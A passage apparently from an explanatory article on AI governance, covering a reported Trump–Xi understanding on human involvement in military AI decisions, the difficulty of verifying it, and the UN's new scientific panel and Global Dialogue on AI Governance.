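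Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Two years earlier Xi and President Biden had said, more narrowly, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. No written statement from the talks mentions the new understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and nobody has defined a "major" operation. Compliance would be nearly impossible to check, since an officer who approves whatever the machine recommends would still count as human involvement.

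There seems to be no public report that the dialogue has held a formal session or that the incident channel is running. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's results may already be close to the most that current relations allow.

### The United Nations

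The UN has taken on the less contentious work of establishing facts. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, much as an older UN panel does for climate change. It also created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body can carry out inspections or impose rules, and the panel does not cover military AI.

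A shared account of the evidence could still help. Governments that disagree about how much AI helps a would-be bioterrorist are unlikely to agree on what to do about it, and most can't run the tests themselves. But the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, and in Shenzhen Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The campaigners for red lines asked for an agreement by the end of 2026, but the governments that would have to sign it have not begun negotiating.
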